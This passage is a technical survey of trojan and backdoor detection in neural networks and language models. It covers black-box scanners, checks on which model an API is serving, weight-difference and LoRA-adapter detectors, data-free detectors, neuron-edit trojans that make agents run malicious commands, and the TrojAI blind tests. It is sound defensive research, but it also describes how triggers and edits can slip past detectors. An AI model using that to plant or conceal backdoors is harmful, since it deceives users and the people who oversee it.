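Some scanners for language models need token probabilities but not weights. BAIT uses these probabilities to reconstruct a payload. If an API returned only text, the first step of BAIT's search would take 640,000 queries to sample one continuation for each combination of its 20 prompts and 32,000 starting tokens. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes a filter that checks token probabilities while the model is writing. It flags answers with unusually high and steady confidence, because a trojaned model tends to produce its payload this way.

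Other methods work with text alone. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents a filter for trojans that switch off a model's safety training. It needs only the first ten or so tokens of each sampled answer, so the answers don't have to be generated in full. ICLScan examines the model itself by putting example exchanges in the prompt, a few of which demonstrate a new trigger, and checking whether the model adopts that trigger. Trojaned models do so more readily than clean ones. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that ICLScan achieved nearly perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries, but that the examiner must already know the type of payload.

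Hasan and Hossain's own method requires only a way to recognise malicious output. They give the model an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", use its answer as the next prompt, and repeat this up to ten times. They hope the text will drift towards what the model learned in fine-tuning. With 20 starting prompts, or at most 200 queries per model, they found trojans in five of six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Repeating the same prompt instead found a trojan in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

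Of the chains, 19.2% set off a trojan. If chains were independent, 20 of them would find a trojan 98.6% of the time, but no chain set off a trojan in one model, so further chains may add little. The experiment was also unusually favourable to detection. Trojan examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data. Most of them concerned stolen credentials, and one of the supposedly neutral starting prompts was "I lost my credentials can you help". The payloads were fixed warning phrases that a keyword search could recognise, yet the search still raised two false alarms on clean models.

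A conversation of this kind may also never meet the trigger's conditions. Wen and colleagues combined their length trigger with a phrase, so the trojan activated only when both were present. A tester who tried every length without the phrase, or the phrase at the wrong length, would not activate it.

### Checking which model is being served

A customer who tests a model through an API learns only about the model that answered those queries. The provider can replace it the next day, or send only some requests to a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits "shadow" APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and reports cases of substitution and deceptive claims about which model the customer was using. The usual motive is to save money, but a trojaned model could reach a customer in the same way.

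Ordinary changes make a substitution hard to prove. Providers choose the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and may add hidden instructions or penalties for repetition without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for this. The customer needs a copy of the advertised model's weights and uses it to score each answer from the API:

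z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the t-th token, the negative logarithm of its probability under the advertised model. Hₜ is the expected surprisal at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal. If an answer's expected surprisal is 120 with a standard deviation of 10, and its actual surprisal is 155, then z is 3.5. The test uses the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, which accounts for most of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3.

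The test used 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in API charges, and had a false positive rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But the detection rate was zero in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model.

That failure matters for trojans because a trojaned copy can be even closer to the original than an earlier release is. It may write almost the same text on inputs without the trigger, so such a test would find nothing unusual to count. A provider could also send only one request in a thousand to the trojaned copy. All 200 of the customer's requests would then miss it 82% of the time, and any that reached it would still need to contain the trigger.

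Token probabilities are much more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that they can reveal a single step of fine-tuning, even though the same model doesn't return the same numbers every time. However, only some APIs supply them. A detected change is also not evidence of a trojan, because the provider may have had an honest reason for it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, compression and new hidden instructions among the changes a deployed model can undergo. A customer who detected a change would know only that any earlier examination of the model no longer applies.

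*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software test reliably identifies the served model when the provider is determined to deceive. A provider that recognises the test prompts can use the genuine model to answer them. The paper considers secure hardware the stronger option because it can issue a signed statement of which code and weights are running. A customer could then confirm that the served model is the one someone examined, but that model may still contain a trojan that the examination missed.

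## Experiments with and without a clean model to compare against

An examiner who has the weights of both the suspect model and a clean one can compare them directly, number by number. If W is a weight matrix in the suspect and W_ref is the same matrix in the reference model, the comparison starts with the difference

ΔW = W − W_ref.

Subtracting the original model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning. Suppose a supplier has fine-tuned a public language model, and one weight has changed from 0.8122 to 0.8130. The difference of 0.0008 is the effect of the supplier's training, which can't be seen from 0.8130 alone. Real changes are about this small. In models that Khilar fine-tuned, the total change was between 0.06% and 0.11% of the size of the original weights. The grammar and facts already encoded in the public model cancel out, so a trojan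 planted during fine-tuning makes up a much larger share of the difference than of the full weights.

Comparing two models also cancels out any trojan that both contain. Hu and colleagues planted a trojan during a model's initial training, and it survived all the later stages. Comparing the finished model with the one produced by initial training would have cancelled out the trojan along with the grammar both had learned.

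### Why a clean reference is rarely available

Training a reference model from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power. Fu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *FREEEAGLE* that uploaded models often come without even validation data. For a task such as diagnosing a rare disease, the data are private and a model hub can't easily collect a substitute.

Even a buyer with the original data and plenty of computing power might not be able to train a clean model whose weights are worth subtracting from the suspect model's, because two clean training runs produce different weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) discusses one reason, which is that the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Suppose unit 1 in a network responds to red and unit 2 responds to round edges. Another network could have them the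 other way round and give exactly the same answers. A layer of 512 units has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, and training that starts from random numbers does not favour any of them. Subtracting one such network's weights from another's therefore compares units that do different jobs. If the two sets of weights are unrelated and similar in size, the difference is about 1.4 times as large as either, so nothing useful has cancelled.

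Fine-tuning mostly keeps a model's units in the same order, so the public model that a supplier started from can serve as a reference. But it is less informative than a clean fine-tune would be, because the differences between the two models include the effects of the supplier's legitimate training as well as the trojan.

### Finding a trigger word without running the model

Khilar tested how much an examiner can learn from the base model and a few clean fine-tunes of it. The trojaned models answered questions about capital cities. They normally gave the right answer even if the user suggested a wrong one, but they agreed with the wrong answer when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys, similar phrases such as "Basalt ledger:" followed by honest answers.

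The examiner looks for tokens to which the fine-tuned model has become unusually sensitive:

1. Run the base model on every token in the vocabulary, after a few neutral sentence openings, and record the list of numbers x(k) with which each token k reaches each early layer. The examiner already trusts this model and has to do this only once.
2. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's in the matrices that receive those numbers.
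3. Multiply the difference by x(k) and measure the length of the result. This gives the token a raw score, σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖, averaged over the matrices at that point in the network.
4. Calculate the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and find each token's mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k).
5. Convert the suspect's raw scores into standard scores, z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
6. Take each token's highest standard score across the early layers, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

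The fourth and fifth steps are necessary because the raw scores mostly reflect the base model. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model and found a correlation of 0.78 between their raw scores, so one set predicts about 61% of the variation in the other. Whatever the new task is, fine-tuning tends to change the weights along directions that are already strong in the base model. Tokens whose representations lie along those directions get high scores every time.

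Suppose "the" has a raw score of 50 in the suspect model and "ledger" has a raw score of 12. If clean fine-tunes give "the" an average of 48 with a standard deviation of 4, its standard score is 0.5. If they give "ledger" an average of 4 with a standard deviation of 1, its standard score is 8, which ranks it above "the". In a direct test on three trojaned models, ranking by standard score put a trigger token first every time, while ranking by raw score never did.

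Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before creating new triggers to test it. The procedure then returned a trigger token as its top candidate for all 14 ordinary trojans, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which both have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. It also succeeded on all six trojans in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left those out of the count because the model had learned the task poorly.

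The 14 models contained only six different triggers, each a two-word phrase followed by a colon. Each trigger word also appeared in some of the decoys, so an examiner who finds "ledger" has a strong lead but still has to find "Quartz". A trigger made of digits or very short words would never appear as the answer. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the trojan.

Finding the trigger word is also different from finding the part of the model that produces the behaviour. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value, the trojan still worked 97% of the time. Deleting the recovered token from prompts before the model received them was a simpler repair. Across six trojaned models, this cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% and left clean accuracy at 88%.

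### What happens as the reference gets worse

In an earlier experiment, Khilar compared the same trojaned models with three references. The trigger was "Zenith protocol:", which the model splits into the tokens "Zen", "ith", "protocol" and a colon. The best reference was a clean twin trained from the same random seed. The next was a clean fine-tune whose training data contained no phrases of this kind, and the last was the base model alone. Each cell gives the ranks from three training runs, out of 49,152 tokens.

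| Reference | "protocol" | "Zen" | Best token found only in decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin, same seed | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 12, 103 |
| Clean fine-tune | 1, 2, 1 | 12, 37, 24 | 3, 8, 6 |
| Base model only | 1, 3, 5 | 20, 168, 250 | 2, 15, 14 |

With only the base model as a reference, "protocol" still ranked in the top five, but an examiner who checked only the first candidate would have missed it in two of three runs. The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of the reference, because the ranks for the twin are based on standard scores and the others on raw scores. The fragment "ith" showed the opposite effect, ranking in the thousands with the twin and in the top 20 with the other references.

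A frequent word can also rise in the ranking without any trojan. When Khilar compared the clean twin with the base model, "protocol" ranked 107th, compared with 18,686th for the clean fine-tune without such phrases. Training the model to behave differently after the phrase moved the word the rest of the way into the top five.

The clean fine-tunes used for the standard scores don't have to be trained on the supplier's task. In one test, models trained on an unrelated task worked for all six triggers. How they were trained matters more than the task. When Khilar used the scores to decide whether a model had a trojan at all, two of six clean models caused false alarms because their training had changed the weights in smaller steps. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a common size removed both.

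An examiner therefore needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes. Making the fine-tunes takes little compute for a model with 360 million parameters but a lot for one with 70 billion. Khilar did not test the full method on models with more than half a billion parameters. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the raw scores against the base model ranked "protocol" between 370th and 666th.

### Learning from collections of labeled models

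An examiner who lacks a close reference might still have many models that are known to be clean or trojaned. MNTD compares such models by their answers, but Huster and colleagues compare their weights. They use logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a model has a trojan as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · T + b)).

Here T is the list of the suspect model's weights, w is a list of coefficients learned from the labeled models, and b is a constant. A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, far too many to learn a coefficient for each from a few dozen examples, so Huster and colleagues first select the 1,000 weights that are individually best at separating clean from trojaned models.

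A simpler idea is to look for larger weights, since trojaned models have to react strongly to a small trigger. Huster and colleagues tested this on a collection of image classifiers and found that the average weight sizes of clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than guessing. A classifier that considered the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the trojans had left some trace in the weights.

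The full method did much better on several of TrojAI's collections of test models. When all models of a given design had started from the same public model, subtracting that model's weights raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 for object detection, from 0.97 to 0.99 for image classification and from 0.90 to 0.97 for question answering. Subtraction helps because Huster and colleagues also rescale each model's weights, and rescaling the differences is more informative than rescaling the original values. Without rescaling, subtracting the same numbers from every model would not make clean and trojaned models easier to separate with a linear rule.

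Models trained from random weights have no common starting point to subtract, and their units are in different orders. Huster and colleagues therefore sorted the weights in each layer from smallest to largest, which discards their positions. On a separate collection of image classifiers, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits, from 0.71 to 1.0 for small photographs and from 0.44 to 0.90 for road signs. Sorting made detection worse for models fine-tuned from a common source, where the positions are meaningful, and the AUC of one group fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

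The method generally needs about 50 labeled models that share the suspect's architecture and resemble it in other ways. The AUC was 0.52 on a TrojAI collection whose test models had different triggers and training conditions from the labeled ones. Detection can still work when only the trigger differs. In a smaller experiment, a detector trained on one trigger had an AUC of at least 0.83 on another.

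Detection was also harder in some more complex language models. Huster and colleagues suggest that a model with spare capacity can store a trojan without disturbing much else, and recommend using models no larger than the task requires. A company could follow this advice when training a small classifier, but not when downloading a general-purpose language model.

### Detecting trojans in adapters

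Many people share fine-tuned language models as LoRA adapters, small files that modify a public base model. An adapter contains pairs of narrow matrices, A and B, and the user adds each product BA to one of the base model's weight matrices. Each product is the difference ΔW between the fine-tuned and base weights, so the examiner can compute it from the adapter without subtracting the base model's weights.

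*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.00 on unseen adapters in three model families, using only the adapters' weights. But a value that suggests a trojan in one model family may suggest a clean adapter in another. According to Khilar, a detector of this kind needed 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters for each base model.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tried a much simpler statistic. The adapters turned a language model into a filter for malicious prompts, and the trojan made the filter accept any prompt that began with a certain citation of an internet standard. Lelle calculated the typical size of the change in each of the 196 matrices that an adapter modifies, then took the standard deviation of those sizes. The table gives the results in units of 0.0001.

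| | Base model with 1.5 billion parameters | Base model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Range for clean adapters | 1.024–1.052 | 0.578–0.632 |
| Range for trojaned adapters | 1.062–1.119 | 0.573–0.642 |
| Average shift caused by poisoning | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

In the smaller model, poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters. In the larger one, the shift was about a quarter of the normal variation, and the random seed mattered more than the poison. Adapters with the same number of poisoned examples differed by up to 0.064 between seeds, while adapters with the same seed differed by at most 0.027 across all amounts of poison. Lelle concludes that collecting more clean adapters would not help, because the ranges for clean and trojaned adapters overlap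 heavily. A clean adapter trained with the same seed might help, as the twin did in Khilar's experiment, but a recipient has neither the seed nor the training data.

Weak trojans could have lowered the AUC for the larger model, but they can't be the main explanation. The average attack success rate was 6% with three poisoned examples but 96% with 15, and at 15 the average value of the statistic was the same as for clean adapters. The larger model learned the trojan from fewer examples and with smaller changes to its weights.

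Both results come from only four clean adapters per model. No false positives among four is statistically compatible with a false positive rate of 50%. In a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic had an AUC of 0.56, but four other statistics perfectly separated three clean adapters from three trojaned ones. With groups that small, a statistic unrelated to trojans has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

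The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank, which is the width of its narrow matrices. The threshold that worked at rank 16 missed every trojaned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This problem is easier to solve, because adapter files normally state their rank and an examiner can set a separate threshold for each rank.

Lelle's other method, which runs each adapter on a fixed set of 41 candidate phrases, also worked on the larger model without adjustment. It tests whether any of the phrases makes the filter accept malicious prompts, so its success depends on whether any of them resembles the trigger. In the smaller model, trojans trained on one citation of an internet standard also responded to other citations of internet standards, but much less to similar citations of security guidelines. For a different trigger, which imitated an administrator's authorisation,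 the main test could not distinguish trojaned adapters from a clean one unless the set included the trigger phrase or a close variant.

The decline with model size is consistent with the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference models available.

### Detectors that need no clean data

A hub often has neither a reference model nor a clean sample. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, designed a detector called DF-TND that can start from images of random noise. It searches for a small change to each image that makes the network's internal activity as strong as possible, then measures how much each label's score rises:

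L_k = average of [f_k(changed image) − f_k(original image)].

Here f_k is the network's score for label k before it converts scores into probabilities. If L_k is far above normal for some label k, DF-TND reports a trojan that targets k. The method assumes that the trojan creates a shortcut that works on any input, even noise, and that searching for strong internal activity will find it.

On ten trojaned and ten clean models, DF-TND had an AUC of about 0.99. Its AUC was 0.70 for weak trojans with an attack success rate of 30%. DL-TND, a companion method that uses a few clean images of each class, had an AUC of 0.82 on the same models. The two methods performed almost equally when the attack success rate was 65% or more, so clean images added little for those trojans.

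Fu and colleagues found that DF-TND failed on many other models and developed FreeEagle as an alternative. FreeEagle splits the network at a middle layer and examines only the second half. For each class, it searches for a list of features that makes the second half as confident as possible in that class. It then records the small probabilities the network gives to the other classes. If the network has learned to favour the target label over other evidence, that label should receive slightly more probability than the rest.

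FreeEagle averages these leftover probabilities for each label and calculates

(max − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1),

where max is the highest average, and Q1 and Q3 are the values that separate the lowest and highest quarters of the averages from the rest. If the highest average is 0.020, Q3 is 0.005 and Q1 is 0.002, the result is 5. Clean models for colour images usually score about 1. An unusually low score is suspicious too. The classes "cat" and "dog" resemble each other, so one of them can stand out even in a clean model, and a second label raised by a trojan makes it stand out less. FreeEagle therefore measures how far the score is from the usual clean value in either direction.

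The table shows the share of trojaned models that each of three detectors caught at false positive rates of 5% or less. Only Neural Cleanse had clean images.

| Trojan | FreeEagle | DF-TND | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, patch that works on every class | 99% | 23% | 100% |
| Road signs, patch that works only on certain classes | 89% | 19% | 21% |
| Small photographs, patch | 98% | 0% | 90% |
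| Small photographs, colour filter | 85% | 0% | 13% |
| Sheep in a green meadow | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| All trojaned models together | 65% | 11% | 28% |

DF-TND did better in a deeper network, where it detected 76% of patches and 90% of colour filters that worked on every class. Fu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks let it reconstruct clearer images. FreeEagle doesn't reconstruct images and can search for each class separately, which explains its advantage on triggers that work only on certain classes. FreeEagle took about 18 minutes to check a road-sign model, while Neural Cleanse took ten hours.

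FreeEagle's overall detection rate of 65% is lower than most of its results for individual attacks. For those results, Fu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each combination of dataset, network and trigger, using 30% of the labeled clean and trojaned models. A hub's operators don't know which attack they face and would have to use one threshold for all of them, as in the overall test. FreeEagle needs no clean images to examine a model, but it still needs other models to establish what score is normal.

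The detector also needs enough classes to identify an outlier. When the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, it caught 99% of trojans in models with 43 classes but only 73% in models with ten. Its other main assumption is that the trojan can be detected in the second half of the network. When Fu and colleagues confined the trojan to the first half, detection fell to 44% for road signs, but the attack success rate also fell to about 5%.

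### When a few neurons stand out

If an attacker has changed only a small part of a model, the rest of the model can serve as the reference. In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft edited fewer than ten neurons in a model's last feed-forward layer to plant trojans that make an AI agent run a malicious command. In one model with 8 billion parameters, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that layer gave an attack success rate of at least 98.8%, and the payload never appeared in the tests without a trigger.

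Zeng and colleagues asked AI agents to help find signs of the edits, and combined two checks from that work with three based on their own knowledge of the attack. The checks look for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small for the layer, whose two sets of incoming weights are unusually similar, or whose outgoing weights strongly favour one token. A classifier that used all five checks flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and three of 31 clean ones (9.7%). It had no clean version of the suspect model to compare with, but it was trained on 151 other models labeled as edited or clean. With only 31 clean test models, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be from 2% to 26%.

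The three checks based on knowledge of the attack caught 80% of edited models at the same false positive rate. The two checks from the agents caught 91.4% when used alone, but also flagged 32% of clean models. All the edited models were variants of three base models and contained the same kind of edit, so the results don't show how well the classifier would detect other trojans.

Zeng and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to audit models directly. Each audit could take up to two hours, and the auditor received one model and no information about the attack.

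| Auditor | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors rarely flagged a clean model, so a flag from either was strong evidence of an edit. A verdict of "clean" was weaker evidence, because Claude Opus 5.5 gave it to 41% of the edited models. GPT-6 Astra never judged a model clean.

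These trojans are easier to spot than a change spread across the whole layer because each edited neuron has to change more. Suppose the total change to a layer, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is C. If seven neurons share it equally, each changes by C/√7, about 41 times more than the C/√12,000 each would change if 12,000 neurons shared it. If the larger change is ten standard deviations of the normal variation between neurons, it stands out, because the most extreme of 12,000 ordinary neurons is usually only about four standard deviations from the average. The smaller change is then about a quarter of a standard deviation, so no single neuron looks unusual.

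A shift of that size in all 12,000 neurons could still be visible in their average, but only to an examiner who knew what the average should be. Clean fine-tuning also shifts many neurons, and in Lelle's larger model, changing the random seed alone caused bigger differences than the poison did. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a model with its declared base whenever possible, because fine-tuning and compression change the weights broadly, while the trojan edits they studied change a few weights a lot. That comparison would expose an edit of seven neurons in an otherwise unchanged model. To detect a trojan planted by fine-tuning, the examiner would also need to know how clean fine-tuning changes the same base.

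## Blind tests of detectors

Most reported detection rates come from researchers who tested their own method on models they had trained or chosen. They knew which models contained trojans and could pick triggers that suited the method. Neural Cleanse flagged all six trojaned models in the paper that introduced it, but only 41% of the trojaned photograph classifiers that Edraki and colleagues assembled for *Odyssey*. In a blind test, an outside organiser trains the models, mixes clean ones with trojaned ones and keeps the labels secret. A team then can't adjust its detector to fit the labels, and false alarms count against it as much as misses do.

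### How TrojAI tested detectors

The largest blind tests were part of TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and several partner laboratories trained the models and ran the tests, while contracted research teams built the detectors. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds added text classification, question answering, object detection, agents that navigate simulated worlds, malware detectors and, from April 2024, large language models. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in all, about half of them trojaned.

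Each round had a public set of labelled models for teams to learn from and a hidden set for testing their detectors. In June 2020, the public set contained 1,000 models and the test set 100. A team packaged its detector as a program and sent it to NIST, which ran it on a machine with no internet connection and published the score on a leaderboard. The organisers withheld the test models because they wanted automatic detectors, and people could have inspected released models by hand.

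Detectors also had to run within a time limit, which was ten minutes per model in the object-detection round of August 2022. Older searches such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours. A team led by Purdue University cut its search to a few minutes by first pushing all of a model's candidate boxes towards the target class at once, then concentrating on the few that responded.

The organisers aimed for models with high accuracy and resistance to adversarial examples, so that detectors couldn't succeed just by finding badly trained models. They also trained many models on decoys, such as correctly labelled images with the trigger on a class it wasn't meant to affect, so that the model had to learn the exact condition that activates the trojan. False positives still remained a problem throughout the programme, and many turned out to be ordinary misclassification errors.

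In the early rounds, the organisers scored detectors by cross-entropy. Always answering "50%" gives a score of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a team had to get below half of that to beat the round. A detector reaches this mark if it assigns the correct answer a probability of about 71% every time. In August 2020, a detector from a team at Indiana University Bloomington had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score for always answering "50%". It ranked models better than chance, but it often gave a wrong answer a probability close to 100%. After the programme switched to AUC, such a detector could get a respectable score, although its stated probabilities would have badly misled a user who trusted them.

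### Results by round

The table gives the best AUC the teams report for two approaches in selected rounds. A dash marks a round missing from the source tables.

| Round | Models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 0.93 | – |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 0.92 | – |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
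| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | – | 0.97 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detection | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic classification | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 | – |

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because teams could submit a new version about every twelve hours and report their best result. The trigger inversion results also cover only the 17 of 24 detection rounds in which the approach worked acceptably.

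Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially for the larger models of later rounds, but the table only partly supports this. Weight analysis did equally well in August 2022 and better a month later, then fell far behind in February 2023. According to the Purdue team, this is because the object detectors of August 2022 had only two architectures and one dataset, which suits a classifier trained on labeled models, while the object detectors of February 2023 came from various datasets and architectures. The term "trigger inversion" is also used loosely here, since BAIT, one of the two methods with a perfect score in April 2024, reconstructs the payload rather than the trigger.

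Weight analysis is much faster, at least on small models. One team took about ten minutes to check all the models in a round of PDF malware detectors. But the analysis produces only a suspicion score, and several teams suggest using it to choose which models to examine with a slower search.

### Which trojans were hard to find

The organisers also studied where good detectors made mistakes. For each detector, they fitted a decision tree to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would classify that model correctly, then measured how much each property contributed to the prediction.

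In September 2022, they examined 96 detectors from six teams. The detectors correctly classified 86.9% of models with more than 15 classes but only 76.2% of models with fewer, perhaps because an unusual class is harder to identify among only a few. Accuracy on trojaned models was more than 20% lower when none of the triggers was a colour filter over the whole image. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, searches designed for patches missed nearly all colour filters. The TrojAI teams knew that filters would occur and had 288 labeled models to practise on.

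In September 2021, detectors correctly classified 90.9% of question-answering models with a single-word trigger and 76.7% of those with a phrase trigger. In August 2022, they correctly classified 66.7% of object-detection models with a trigger that changed an object's label, compared with 89.1% of the other object-detection models.

The Indiana team offered a theoretical account of such differences, using the total variation distance between the honest task and the trojaned one. Let p be the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work if someone added it. Let β be how often triggered inputs occur in the trojaned task, relative to the ordinary inputs they came from. If triggered inputs practically never occur in normal data, the distance is at most about

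βp / (1 + βp).

With β = 0.1, the limit is 0.09 for a trigger that works on every input and 0.01 for one that works on a tenth of them. The team argues that a smaller distance makes a trojan harder to detect. This is consistent with Neural Cleanse's difficulty with triggers that work on only one class.

The findings about individual properties are tentative at best. In the February 2021 round, the organisers had about 300 models to represent some 900 million possible combinations of settings, and several properties varied uncontrolled. Reese and colleagues write in one place that a higher poisoned fraction made these trojans harder to detect, and in another that a lower one did. High clean accuracy made detection harder in September 2022, but low accuracy did so in February 2021.

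### Weak trojans

A weak trojan, one that works only some of the time, is still useful to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three attempts works is 66%. Such a trojan may well escape detection. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a pattern that changes how the model classifies more than 99% of images, which a weak trojan's trigger would not do. In laboratory tests, DF-TND did much worse on weak trojans, and BAIT missed two of them.

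TrojAI's results are less consistent. In February 2021, detectors had more trouble with models that were less accurate on triggered test images, a sign of a less reliable trojan. The object-detection rounds measured performance on triggered images with a standard score from 0 to 1. In August 2022, detectors correctly classified 74.6% of models that scored 0.40 or less and 87.5% of those that scored higher. In February 2023 the pattern reversed, and detectors correctly classified 91.4% of models that scored below 0.74 and 72.4% of the others.

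The rounds also contained fewer weak models than an examiner might encounter. The organisers set aside 28,235 models that either failed their accuracy criteria or were not needed. An attacker who accepts a modest success rate does not have to meet those criteria.

### Detectors that fit one round

The organisers ran the detectors from three of the image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. The task was the same in all three, but many detectors did well only on the round they were built for. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models and poorly on the others. The Purdue team's detectors generalised better with each round, and some of its February 2021 entries also did well on the August 2020 models.

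Overfitting was visible within a round too. In February 2021, three consecutive submissions from the Purdue team scored very well on the public training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the round. Because teams could submit repeatedly, they might also have gradually fitted their detectors to the test set. The organisers checked for this with another hidden set, and scores on it were not much worse.

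Adapting a detector to a new kind of model was harder still. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works for images often fails for text, and that teams had to do a lot of work to adapt even a sound idea. A change of data within one kind of task could also make a detector fail. The linear weight classifier by Huster and colleagues had an AUC of 0.96 on the object-detection models of August 2022, but none of its seven configurations got above 0.56 on those of February 2023. In the image round of September 2022, one team's detectors correctly classified 95% of models with one architecture and 67% of those with another.

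The best settings for a detector also differ between rounds. In September 2022, Huster and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.99 whether or not the weights were sorted before classification. For question answering in August 2023, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. A TrojAI team could discover this by testing both versions on labeled models, but a company with one suspect model would have to choose a version without knowing which works better.

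### The Trojan Detection Challenges

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, also used hidden answers. In 2022, it provided four collections of image classifiers, for handwritten digits, road signs and two sets of small photographs. Each collection had 250 labeled training models, half of them trojaned. Huster and colleagues measured their AUCs of 0.87 to 1.0 on training models they had set aside from these collections, because the labels of the competition's test models were not available.

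*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 challenge, which turned to language models. The organisers planted 1,000 trojans in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using 100 payloads with ten triggers each. Participants received the weights, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. A second track used a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

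The organisers ranked entries by the average of two scores. One measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when it received the participants' strings. The other, recall, measured how closely those strings resembled the planted triggers. For one payload with planted triggers Y and submitted strings X, it was

recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over the triggers y in Y, and the maximum is over the strings x in X. BLEU is a measure of similarity that counts shared sequences of up to four words. If a trigger and a guess are both eight words long and have one run of four words in common, the score is about 0.35. A recall of 0.16 therefore doesn't mean that someone found 16% of the triggers.

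| Method | Payload produced | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| UAT, a baseline | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | – | 0.14–0.17 |

GCG is a gradient-guided search over tokens. The large gap between its two rows also shows how much results depend on how people run a method. The winners found, for instance, that the search went much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated payload, but someone examining a real suspect model has no known triggers.

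The winning entry's strings could make the model produce almost any of the payloads, but they resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most recovered strings did not match the triggers, and suggests that the gap between the payload and trigger scores may grow with model size.

### When other strings also work

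Maloyan and colleagues call such strings unintended triggers. They tried several scoring functions to separate planted triggers from unintended ones, and none succeeded. A search that started from a planted trigger could easily find a string that scored better. The organisers trained the final models to make this less common, but it still happened.

If a search can find strings that nobody planted but that still make a model produce the payload, a working string is weak evidence of a trojan, because the same search might get the same text from a clean model. The 2023 challenge tested trigger recovery rather than trojan detection. It gives no false positive rate for this kind of evidence, because every model in it was trojaned and the participants knew what to look for.

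Unintended triggers are also a poor basis for repairing a model. A customer who blocked every string the winning team found would probably leave the planted triggers working. Similarly, in one of Neural Cleanse's face models, disabling neurons to counter a recovered pattern left the attacker's trigger active.

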